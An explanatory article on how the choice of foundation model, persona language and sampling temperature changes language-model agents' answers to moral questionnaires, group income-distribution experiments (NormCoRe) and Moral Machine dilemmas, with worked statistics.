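# How the choice of foundation model and persona language changes the moral and fairness judgements of language-model agents

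## How a language-model agent comes to give a moral judgement

A language-model agent is a trained language model that has been given a role, a set of instructions and sometimes a memory, and that answers questions or acts in that role. The role is often a persona, a description of a person whom the agent is told to be. Since about 2023, researchers have put moral questions to such agents in large numbers, such as whether it is ever justifiable to cheat on taxes, whether hard work should bring higher pay, and whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. They analyse the replies much as a pollster analyses replies from people. Such a study is an agent survey, and the answers it collects, about what is right, fair, acceptable or justified, are normative judgements.

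Some researchers hope to use agents in place of human participants, who are slow and expensive to recruit. Others want to know what values a model expresses before anyone uses it to share out resources or settle disputes. In both cases, the answers depend on choices that don't arise in a survey of people, such as which model to use. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents agree on a principle for distributing income, and the results changed with the underlying model and the language of the persona description.

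### Training

An agent's foundation model is the trained language model it runs on, such as a particular version of GPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, a computer picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

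*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, divides their training into two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. Post-training then uses a smaller set of human-written examples or human ratings of the model's output to adapt the model so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Either phase could affect a moral answer. The pre-training text contains many people's opinions and patterns in how a veteran or a pastor tends to talk. Post-training makes some replies more likely than others and can teach a model to decline certain questions. A researcher who sees only the finished model's answers cannot tell directly which phase produced them.

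A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training. Models in the same family can still answer differently, so a result for GPT-4o may not hold for GPT-4.1. Researchers therefore choose a version as well as a brand.

### From persona to rating

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) published their full prompts in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, so readers can follow a single answer through their procedure. They tested fifteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, all of which now have successors.

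The procedure starts with a persona. Costa and colleagues took 100 descriptions from an existing collection, including a factory worker fighting for compensation after an injury caused by negligence, "a Chinese retailer who sells on eBay" and a researcher who studies moose. Few of the descriptions mention a moral view, so the model has to supply one from what it associates with such a person. The personas in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave only the respondent's country: "You are from China" or "You are from the USA".

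The researcher also chooses the persona language, meaning the language of the persona description, and the language of the question. These can differ, as when a Mandarin description precedes an English question, but many studies change both together. When Haslett and colleagues ran their survey in Chinese, they put every part of the prompt into Chinese, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the persona language from the effect of the question's language.

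The model then receives an instruction. Costa and colleagues began theirs with "You are roleplaying as the following persona:", followed by the persona description and one item, meaning a single question or statement from a questionnaire. For example, a model playing a factory worker might receive the item "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." Costa and colleagues instructed the model to start its reply with a number from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and then give its reasoning. These choices are all framing, which covers the wording of a question, the order and labels of the answers, and the point of view from which the question is asked, but not the matter being judged. Costa and colleagues also sent each item as a separate request so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, whereas a person filling in the same questionnaire on paper sees all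 the items together.

The model now processes the entire prompt and produces a numerical score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including the six digits that count as answers. The softmax formula turns those six scores into probabilities:

pₙ = exp(zₙ / T) / [exp(z₀ / T) + exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₅ / T)]

Here zₙ is the score for rating n, pₙ is the probability of that rating, exp is the exponential function, and T is the temperature, which the researcher can usually set. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores. The formula leaves out every token except the six digits, which is reasonable only if the prompt makes a digit nearly certain to be the first token of the reply.

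The scores in the following example are invented.

| Rating | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.0 | 4.5% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 12.2% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 33.0% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 36.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 12.2% | under 0.01% |

At T = 1 the exponential of the score for rating 3 is 7.39, and the six exponentials add up to 22.36, so the probability of a 3 is 7.39 / 22.36, or 33.0%. At T = 0.1 the scores for 3 and 4 become 20 and 21. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to 1, so a rating of 4 becomes 2.72 times as likely as a 3.

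The mean rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. At T = 1:

(0 × 0.016) + (1 × 0.045) + (2 × 0.122) + (3 × 0.330) + (4 × 0.365) + (5 × 0.122) = 3.35

The variance measures how far the answers scatter around that mean. To calculate it, we square each rating's distance from 3.35 and multiply the square by that rating's probability. The six results are 0.18, 0.25, 0.22, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.33, which add up to 1.18. The same calculation at T = 0.1 gives a mean of 3.73 and a variance of 0.20.

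The lower temperature removed most of the scatter and raised the average by more than a third of a point, even with the same model, persona and question. At a temperature of zero, the computer always takes the highest-scoring token. The factory worker would then answer 4 every time, with zero variance, and the results would not show that 3 had been almost as likely. Costa and colleagues set the temperature at 0.1. When they varied it for five OpenAI models, the scatter grew quickly as the temperature rose, while the differences between personas changed more moderately.

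A single draw is a poor guide to the underlying probabilities, so researchers repeat each question several times. In the invented example, ten draws at T = 0.1 might give seven 4s and three 3s, for an average of 3.7. The standard error of a ten-draw average, roughly how far it typically falls from the true mean, is about 0.14 at T = 0.1 and about 0.34 at T = 1. Costa and colleagues drew ten answers for each combination of 100 personas and 30 items, which took 30,000 requests per model. Haslett and colleagues ran each questionnaire 20 times in each condition.

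Some developers let outsiders see the scores, or equivalent figures, for the most likely next tokens. The researcher can then compute the mean and variance without drawing samples, as in the example. The shortcut carries some risk. Ye and colleagues report that in language tests, the next-token scores have sometimes differed from the choice a model makes when told to pick an answer. They also report that in surveys of values and political opinion, a model's forced choices have differed from what it writes when it can answer freely.

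When a program reads the rating from the digit at the start of a reply, it sometimes finds none. Costa and colleagues found replies that opened with "As a …" and gave a number only later or not at all. They logged 1,924 failed rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash and four for GPT-4.1. If a model still gave no rating for some item after repeated attempts, they dropped that persona for that model, so the models were not all compared on exactly the same personas. Refusals can also exclude whole models. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, five models, including GPT-4o, refused certain items in all 20 runs, such as the one on whether abortion is justifiable. When the prompt gave the models a nationality, only three models had to be left out, so a one-line persona can determine whether a model gives an answer to analyse.

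The order of rating and reasoning matters too, because each token depends on all the text before it. A rating given first cannot be based on the explanation that follows, although the model may have already reasoned in hidden text. If the reasoning comes first, the rating depends on it, and the argument may differ between runs because the model samples its tokens randomly.

The last choice is whether the agents talk to each other. In the two questionnaire studies, every agent answered alone. Deck and colleagues had theirs speak in fixed turns with a shared record of the discussion, so each agent's reply was computed from text that included what earlier agents had said. This adds speaking order and the number of rounds to the settings a researcher must choose. With so many settings, a researcher could try combinations until the agents gave the desired result. Deck and colleagues call this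 "translation hacking" and hope to discourage it by having researchers document and justify every choice.

### The questionnaires and dilemmas

Most agent surveys use questions from research on people. Researchers can then compare the agents' answers with people's answers to the same task, which serve as a human baseline.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) divides moral concern into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents first rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" are to their judgements of right and wrong. They then rate how far they agree with a set of statements, including the one about justice that the factory worker received. Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, and each foundation has six items. Two further items, including one about whether someone was good at math, check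 that respondents are paying attention. According to the scoring sheet, the average politically moderate American scores 20.5 out of 30 on fairness and 12.6 on purity, or about 3.4 and 2.1 per item.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), introduced the second version. It has 36 items, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. Atari and colleagues revised the questionnaire for two main reasons. Earlier research in 27 countries had found that a short form of the original did not measure the same thing everywhere, so comparing countries' scores was unsafe. The original also treated fairness as one thing, whereas the new version separates equality ("Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income") from proportionality ("I think people should be rewarded in proportion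 to what they contribute"). This makes the second version better for studying fairness, because an agent that moved from favouring equal shares to favouring reward by merit might keep the same fairness score on the original, but its scores on the second version would change.

In the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, respondents rate 19 actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The actions include "Claiming government benefits to which you are not entitled", divorce, euthanasia, bribery and the death penalty. Answers differ considerably both within and between countries. In the United States in 2017, 52.8% of respondents called the benefits claim never justifiable, compared with 37.4% in China in 2018. These baselines are ageing, but a survey wave that began in January 2024 covers ethical values again.

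The Moral Machine experiment collected public opinion on what self-driving cars should do when harm is unavoidable. In a typical dilemma, a car with failed brakes can either continue and kill two pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Respondents choose an outcome rather than rate the options, and researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each characteristic of the dilemma matters. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) put similar dilemmas to ChatGPT and other models. Later work such as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model by how closely its preferences match those of the human respondents. A high score therefore shows that the model agrees with a large group of people, but not that its judgements are morally right.

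All these instruments have been public for years, and the questionnaires are available online, some with their scoring keys. Ye and colleagues warn that a model's training data may have included the items, so its answers may reproduce a memorised pattern instead of showing how it would respond to a new case.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

Moral judgements can be "sensitive" to the choice of model, or to any other factor, in three different senses. Suppose three personas have average ratings of 2, 3 and 4 on some item, and each agent gives nearly the same rating each time it rates the item. The researcher then swaps the foundation model.

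Changing the model might raise the three personas' averages from 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 4 and 5. The average answer has then shifted, because every agent agrees more than before, but the differences between agents are the same. Or the averages might stay at 2, 3 and 4 while each agent's replies vary more from one repeat to the next, which means the within-persona noise has increased. Or all three personas might now average 3. The overall mean is then unchanged, but the between-persona spread, the extent to which average answers differ from one persona to another on the same model, has fallen to zero. Researchers who reported only the mean would conclude that changing the model had made no difference.

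Costa and colleagues measure the noise in each persona's answers separately from the spread between personas. They call low noise moral robustness and wide spread moral susceptibility. Separating the two requires asking each agent the same question repeatedly, or having access to the scores, because pooled answers mix them together. If each persona gives the same number of answers, the total variance is the average variance within personas plus the variance of the persona averages. For example, three personas with averages of 2, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.67 between them. If the variance within each persona is 0.20, the pooled answers have a variance of 0.87. Three identical agents, each with a variance of 0.87, would produce the same pooled variance.

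The kind that matters most depends on what the agents are for. A company that uses one agent to decide complaints should worry about noise, since two customers with the same complaint could get different decisions. Someone simulating a population needs a realistic spread of answers. If people disagree, agents that match the human average but all agree with one another represent them poorly. Ye and colleagues find that some studies treat a model as a single individual whose answers should be stable, while others treat it as a population, with each prompt producing another member.

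## Agent groups choosing a principle of justice: the NormCoRe experiment

In a study published in March 2026, Deck and colleagues asked groups of agents to agree on a principle for distributing income. Unlike agents that fill in a questionnaire alone, these agents could influence each other. The study followed the procedure of a well-known experiment with students, which provided a human baseline. Deck and colleagues then repeated their study with other foundation models and in other languages.

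### The experiment with people

The economist John Harsanyi, in the 1950s, and the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), both asked how people would share out income if they did not know which share would be theirs. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls called it, people cannot favour their own position, so their choice should be impartial. Rawls expected them to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued that one thinker cannot work out by reflection what a group of different people would agree on after a discussion, so they decided to test it.

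They recruited students in groups of five at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each student read a booklet that described four principles:

- **Highest floor:** choose the distribution in which the lowest income is as high as possible. This is a simple version of Rawls's view.
- **Highest average:** choose the distribution with the highest average income, as Harsanyi's view suggests.
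- **Average with a floor:** guarantee everyone a minimum income, then choose the highest average that remains possible.
- **Average with a limited range:** cap the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, then choose the highest average that remains possible.

The booklet included the following example. Each numbered column is a possible society, and the figures are yearly household incomes.

| Income class | Share of households | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
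|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

The highest-floor principle selects society 4, and the highest-average principle selects society 1. With a guaranteed floor of $14,000, the third principle rules out societies 1 and 2 and selects society 3, which has a higher average than society 4. With a floor of $12,000 it selects society 1, as Harsanyi's principle would, and with a floor of $15,000 it selects society 4, as Rawls's would. Because the result depends on the floor, students who chose the third principle had to name an amount.

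The students ranked the principles, took a test to check that they understood them, and ranked them again. They then played four rounds for money. In each round, a student chose a principle and drew a slip of paper from a bag. The slip assigned the student to an income class and listed what the student would have received under the other principles. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income.

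After a third ranking, the group discussed which principle to adopt. The students knew that the stakes were higher than before, but they did not see the possible distributions. The group adopted a principle only if all five students voted for it in a secret ballot. If they did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random, so the only reward for agreeing was that the payments would follow the group's chosen principle. Each student then ranked the principles a final time.

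Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran several versions of their experiment, and Deck and colleagues took their baseline from the basic one. In that version, 23 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor, two chose the average with a limited range, one chose each of the other principles, and seven reached no agreement. The other versions changed the stakes, presented the payments as losses, removed all mention of justice or had students earn the income by correcting spelling. Across all versions, 63 of 88 groups chose the average with a floor. Many students wanted to protect the poor while keeping a reason to work and a chance to become rich. One argued for a floor by saying, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

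All seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the organisers inadvertently followed a different procedure. They asked the students to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. North American groups could go back to talking after a failed vote, and discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. Every North American group that had to agree unanimously did so.

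Groups in different countries mostly favoured the same principle but disagreed about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and about $19,700 in Poland. Location and the members' general support for redistribution together explained 57% of the variation in the floor.

### Translating the experiment for agents

The students' experiment depended on participants remembering what had happened, speaking when they had something to say, and noticing when the group was ready to vote, but nobody had to specify how they would do this. A researcher who replaces the students with agents has to decide how each of these will work. Deck and colleagues treat the process as a translation with four layers, and call their method Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe).

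| Layer | Human experiment | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A living person's knowledge and experience | The foundation model |
| Ontological (what kind of subject takes part) | Personality, memory and language | Persona, stored notes, language setting and temperature |
| Interactional | Free conversation | Turns and a limit on the number of rounds |
| Interventional (what the experimenter does) | Spoken instructions, cash and ballots | Written prompts, a recorded balance and automated ballots |

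Some features carry over almost unchanged, such as the income tables, which the agents receive as text. Deck and colleagues call this literal translation. Other features need "explicitation", turning an unstated assumption about people into a definite rule for agents. Under NormCoRe, researchers must list the parts of the original experiment, choose a counterpart for each, justify the choice, and test whether the results depend on it.

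According to the appendix by Deck and colleagues, before each action an agent receives its name, its bank balance, the current stage of the experiment, its own notes and a role description that tells it to behave like a college student. The agent manages its notes itself but must keep them below a character limit, so it may lose details that a full record would preserve.

In the group stage, the prompt also contains the other agents' names and the discussion so far. The agents speak one at a time in a random order, with equal opportunities to speak. The discussion is limited to ten rounds by default. In each round, each agent receives a private prompt to assess its strategy and is asked whether to start a vote. The vote is a two-stage secret ballot, and the program checks that the answers are valid.

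Deck and colleagues left out the comprehension test and did not let agents ask the experimenter questions or propose new principles. They also replaced the cash with a number in the prompt, so an agent that drew a bad slip only saw a lower balance, whereas a student went home with less money. The agents may still choose as if the money mattered, because their training text contains many examples of people caring about money, but the experiment does not test whether the balance had any effect.

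The comparison with the human groups used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To test the effect of the foundation model, Deck and colleagues compared three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B A3B) with three other US models (gpt-oss-120B on its "high" setting, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). The language comparison again used Gemini models, in English, Mandarin and Spanish. All nine models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

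Deck and colleagues ran 33 groups in each model condition so that they could divide them equally among three temperature settings: zero, a random value between 0 and 1, and a random value between 0 and 1.5.

### What the groups chose

The table gives the number of groups with each outcome, as Deck and colleagues report them.

| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited range | No agreement | Total |
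|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| Gemini in English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Gemini in Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Gemini in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

With so few groups, some of these differences could be chance. Fisher's exact test is a way to check. For example, 18 of the 66 groups on Chinese and other US models chose the highest floor. If the models made no difference, those 18 would fall into the two sets of 33 at random, and the probability that exactly k of them would be in the US set is

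P(k) = C(33, k) × C(33, 18 − k) / C(66, 18)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The actual split was 4 and 14. Adding up the probabilities of all splits at least that uneven, in either direction, gives a p-value of 0.012. Chance alone would therefore produce such a gap about once in 86 experiments.

The p-values in the next table are a new calculation from the published counts and do not come from Deck and colleagues.

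| Comparison | Outcome | Groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | Average with a floor | 23 of 34, 29 of 33 | 0.08 |
| People and Gemini | No agreement | 7 of 34, 3 of 33 | 0.30 |
| Chinese and other US models | Highest floor | 14 of 33, 4 of 33 | 0.012 |
| Chinese and other US models | Average with a floor | 15 of 33, 21 of 33 | 0.22 |
| Gemini and other US models | Average with a floor | 29 of 33, 21 of 33 | 0.04 |
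| English and Mandarin | Average with a floor | 30 of 34, 27 of 34 | 0.51 |
| English and Spanish | Average with a floor | 30 of 34, 17 of 34 | 0.001 |
| English and Spanish | No agreement | 4 of 34, 15 of 34 | 0.006 |

People and Gemini agents most often chose the same principle, the average with a floor. Deck and colleagues also conclude that the agent groups were more alike, because 88% of them chose it, compared with 68% of the human groups. The evidence for that difference is weak, because a gap of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time and part of it comes from the procedure in Poland. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results by country imply that at least 19 of the 34 human groups were Polish, including the seven that failed to agree. That leaves at most 15 groups, and 14 of them chose the average with a floor. Gemini groups were therefore no more uniform than groups of North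 American students who had time to finish their discussion.

### Chinese and US models

The models differed most clearly in how often their groups chose the highest floor, which is Rawls's principle. Of the 29 groups on Chinese models that reached agreement, 14 chose it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that only one of the 81 student groups that adopted a principle, across all versions of their experiment, did so.

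The p-value of 0.012 slightly overstates the strength of this result because it comes from testing the outcome with the most striking gap. A chi-squared test of all the outcomes together gives a p-value of about 0.03, although some counts are too small for that test to be accurate. The difference in support for the average with a floor could easily be due to chance.

The published counts also don't show how different the chosen distributions would have been, because they record which principle a group chose but not the amount of the floor. In the booklet's example, a guaranteed floor of $15,000 selects the same society as the highest-floor principle. A group that chose the average with a very high floor could therefore have wanted nearly the same distribution as a group that chose the highest floor, though the two appear in different columns of the table.

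A bigger problem is that three models cannot represent a country, though Deck and colleagues describe the two sets as the Chinese and US "ecosystems". The models differ in more than where their developers are based. Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for programming, for instance, while Qwen3-Omni handles sound and video as well as text. The models also differ in size and in how much they reason before answering. Any of these differences might affect how a group of agents weighs a guaranteed income against a higher average.

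Gemini is also a US model, so its results are a useful check on the apparent national difference. None of the 33 Gemini groups chose the highest floor, compared with four groups on the other US models. Twenty-nine Gemini groups chose the average with a floor, compared with 21 on the other US models, a gap that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The apparent national difference therefore depends on which US models are compared. Support for the average with a floor was 18 percentage points lower on the Chinese models than on the other US models, but 42 points lower than on Gemini.

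Fisher's test also assumes that each group provides independent evidence. Two groups on the same model are less independent than two groups made up of ten different students, because they share everything the model learned in training. If the three Chinese models ran 11 groups each, a single model could have produced 11 of the 14 choices of the highest floor. The published table combines the models, so readers cannot see whether the result came from one of them or all three. Setting the temperature to zero adds to the problem, because groups on the same model then differ only where something else differs, such as the speaking order.

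An analysis has to correct for agents that share a model, and here that would leave very little evidence about countries. Even if every Chinese model chose the highest floor more often than every US model, a test that counted each model once could not give a p-value below 0.10. This is because six models can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways, and two of those divisions, one in each direction, would separate the models that completely.

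The simpler claim that the choice of model matters still holds. Deck and colleagues kept the procedure the same, replaced one set of models with another, and got a very different pattern of choices. A developer who builds a group of agents to divide a budget needs to know that, whether the cause is national culture, model size or something else in the training. To find the cause, researchers would need to test many more models and look at the results for each one separately.

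### English, Mandarin and Spanish

Language had a different effect from the foundation model. In Spanish, 17 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor, compared with 30 in English, mostly because 15 Spanish groups reached no agreement. Among groups that did agree, 17 of 19 chose that principle in Spanish (89%), 27 of 28 in Mandarin and 30 of 30 in English. The difference between English and Spanish in these groups could be chance (p = 0.15).

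The Chinese models reached agreement about as often as Gemini did, in 29 of 33 groups compared with 30 of 33, but they often agreed on a different principle. In this experiment, changing the model mainly affected which principle the groups agreed on, and changing the language mainly affected whether they agreed. A single score for similarity to human choices would not have shown this difference.

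The disagreement in Spanish may have come from the agents' individual preferences. Deck and colleagues found that the rankings of agents working in Spanish were more varied at the start than those of agents working in English or Mandarin, and that more of this variety remained after the discussion. A technical fault in the balloting would not explain these initial differences, although it could also have prevented agreement, for example if the program had rejected more Spanish ballots as invalid.

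It is less clear that the language of the persona was responsible. Deck and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of the language used to create the agents' personas, but the appendix lists the setting as "configurable prompt and agent language", which suggests that the instructions, the four principles and the discussion changed language too. The persona was only a short instruction to behave like a college student, while the description of the principles was longer and more relevant to the choice.

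A small difference in translation could have had a large effect. If the Spanish wording made a guaranteed minimum sound less generous, or made the limit on the income range easier to understand, the agents might have ranked the principles differently for reasons unrelated to their personas. Separating the effect of persona language from that of the rest of the prompt would require mixed-language prompts, such as a Spanish role description followed by English instructions.

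The comparison also used only Gemini models. English groups reproduced the first Gemini result almost exactly, with 88% choosing the average with a floor in both cases, so that result seems stable. The comparison did not test whether Spanish would make agreement harder for agents on DeepSeek or Grok. A model trained on a different amount of Spanish text might respond differently.

The organisers stopped the Polish groups at the first impasse, so the low number of agreements is not evidence that Polish students were unusually stubborn. Researchers would likewise have to rule out effects of the procedure before attributing the Spanish result to Spanish-speaking culture. For example, longer Spanish texts may have filled the agents' limited memory sooner.

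### Translation hacking

The results also show how easily a researcher could support a preferred conclusion with accurate numbers by choosing which models and languages to report. Reporting only the other US models would make agents appear to behave like people. Of those groups, 64% chose the average with a floor and 18% reached no agreement, compared with 68% and 21% of the human groups. Reporting only the Chinese models would appear to support Rawls, and reporting only Gemini in English would make it appear that agents nearly always agree.

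This is the translation hacking that Deck and colleagues warn about. The name resembles "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries many analyses of the same data and reports one that gives a low p-value. Agents make the problem worse because new data are so easy to produce. A researcher who dislikes the decisions of 34 student groups must recruit another 170 students to try again, but rerunning the experiment with agents takes only a changed setting and some computing time.

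Nine models, three languages and three temperature settings make 81 combinations, even before anyone changes the persona, the memory limit or the number of rounds. If a researcher compared agents with people in all 81 combinations at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about four comparisons would appear to show a difference by chance, even if agents and people made exactly the same choices.

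The documentation that NormCoRe requires helps readers see how a reported experiment was done, but not whether the researcher ran other experiments and left them out. Registering the settings in advance would address that problem better. Testing every design choice also takes a lot of work. Deck and colleagues varied the model, language and temperature, but their published table combines the three temperature settings. They did not report how the results changed with a different persona, memory limit or voting procedure.

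Deck and colleagues call findings about agents "time-bound snapshots" because developers keep updating and replacing the models, so even a carefully documented result may not last. A researcher who later got a different result with Gemini 4 could not tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed, unless the older model was still available for comparison.

### What discussion adds

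A group's decision depends on both its members' initial views and their discussion. Deck and colleagues separated these by comparing each agent's private ranking before the discussion with its ranking after the group's decision. The agents' rankings moved towards the group's choice much more than the students' did. This shift is better evidence that agents are unusually uniform than the number of groups that agreed, because it shows how the members' own preferences changed.

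Students also influenced each other, but they kept more of their own views than the agents did. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had complete rankings for 409 students, 93 of whom changed their first choice during the discussion and decision. The number whose first choice was the average with a floor rose from 236 to 287. Only 6% of that principle's initial supporters switched to another, compared with more than half of those who had favoured the highest floor or the limited range.

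In 56 of the 76 student groups that reached unanimity, at least one student voted for the group's principle but preferred another. These students had accepted a compromise, as Rawls had expected some people to do. By contrast, an agent that votes with its group and then ranks the group's choice first no longer reports any disagreement.

Two features of the agent experiment make convergence likely. The agents in a group all had the role of a college student, without the differences in upbringing, income and political views found among real students. They therefore had less to disagree about from the start, and on Gemini the English and Mandarin agents did begin with similar rankings. The long discussion they all read then made their prompts more alike, which should tend to make their answers more alike too.

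The agents also gave their final rankings after the group's decision. By then, an agent's notes could include the adopted principle, and ranking that principle first would fit the preceding text. The change might mean that the arguments had persuaded the agent, that the agent was following the majority, or that the model was continuing a story in which the group had settled the matter. The rankings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

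Researchers could test them by changing what the agents read. An agent that changed its ranking after seeing the arguments without any names or votes would be responding to the arguments, while one that changed only after learning how the others had voted would be conforming. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's research on humans also included a useful control, ten groups in which the experimenters announced the principle and nobody discussed it. If agents moved just as far towards an announced principle, discussion would not be necessary to explain the change.

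The rules of a discussion can also push agents towards or away from agreement. On the influence of speaking order, Deck and colleagues cite Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), who studied how agents fail to keep to their personas when they work together, in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They also cite *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, in which Liang, He and colleagues (2024) used debate to get models to consider different answers. According to Deck and colleagues, the outcome of such debates depends on when they end and how adversarial they are.

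NormCoRe's rules favour agreement in some respects. The agents must reach a unanimous decision, they can see everything the others have said, and the program prompts them in every round to say whether they want to vote. A random speaking order prevents the same agent from always going first, but the first speaker in a particular group can still influence the rest. Running the same group several times with a different first speaker each time could measure this influence.

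When a group of agents makes decisions, convergence reduces the value of adding more members. Five people who reach the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than one, because they may have noticed different things, but five agents with the same model, persona and discussion are likely to share their mistakes. Recording each agent's judgement before the discussion would at least preserve any disagreement that the final vote conceals.

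## How the choice of foundation model changes the judgement

Deck and colleagues varied the foundation model in sets of three and reported one result per set. Other researchers have given the same task to many models, usually without a persona, and reported each model's results separately. This shows the model's effect more directly. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, though a few studies from 2026 cover newer ones.

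### Life-and-death dilemmas

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models, including many versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. A program generated the dilemmas by randomly varying nine features, such as the characters' number and ages, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were in the car or crossing the road. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most of the newer models judged 10,000 dilemmas each.

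The average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how much one feature changes the probability that the car spares a group, averaged over the dilemma's other features. Suppose a model faces 1,000 dilemmas with people on one side and pets on the other, and it saves the people in 800 of them. The probability of survival is 0.8 for people and 0.2 for pets, so the AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The AMCE would be 0 if species made no difference and 1 if the model always saved the people. Because the other features vary at random, they do not systematically favour either side.

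The human respondents' AMCE for species was also about 0.6. GPT-4's was above 0.9, so it chose to save people over pets more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 mostly leaned in the same direction as the human respondents, but more strongly. This doesn't mean GPT-4 is more rigid than a typical person, because the human figure averages the choices of people who disagree. If 80% of respondents always saved the people and 20% always saved the pets, their AMCE would be 0.6.

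Models differed sharply over whether to protect pedestrians or passengers. In the table, a positive AMCE means the model favours pedestrians, and the last column expresses the AMCE as the share of these dilemmas in which the car would spare the pedestrians.

| Respondent | AMCE | Implied share sparing pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.4 | 30% |
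| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, preview and version 001 | −0.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 0.7 | 85% |

The Claude models split into two groups that did not correspond to size or generation. A carmaker that updated Gemini 1.5 Flash from version 001 to the next version would have replaced a model that usually protected passengers with one that usually sacrificed them, under the same product name. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed traffic laws (0.7), while later versions were close to neutral. GPT-4 hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024.

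To compare models overall, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated the straight-line distance between a model's nine AMCEs (m) and those of people (h):

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model that differed from people by 0.3 on each of the nine features would have a distance of √(9 × 0.09), or 0.9. This was the median for proprietary models, which their developers do not release for download. GPT-4 came closest to people, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8, while its successor GPT-4o was further away, at 0.9 to 1.0. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and most of the smaller ones had distances of 1.1 to 1.6.

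Answering by coin toss would give an AMCE of zero on every feature and, based on the study's rounded human values, a distance from people of about 1.1 or 1.2. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was therefore no closer to people than random answers would be, even though it had strong preferences, several of which were opposite to those of the human respondents. A very small model might get the same score because it can't follow the dilemma and answers almost at random, so the distance alone does not distinguish the two cases.

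*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covered 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, and found that larger models tended to judge more like people. The distance between model and human judgements was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10. At that rate, a model ten times larger would be about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and some of the improvement may reflect larger models understanding the task better.

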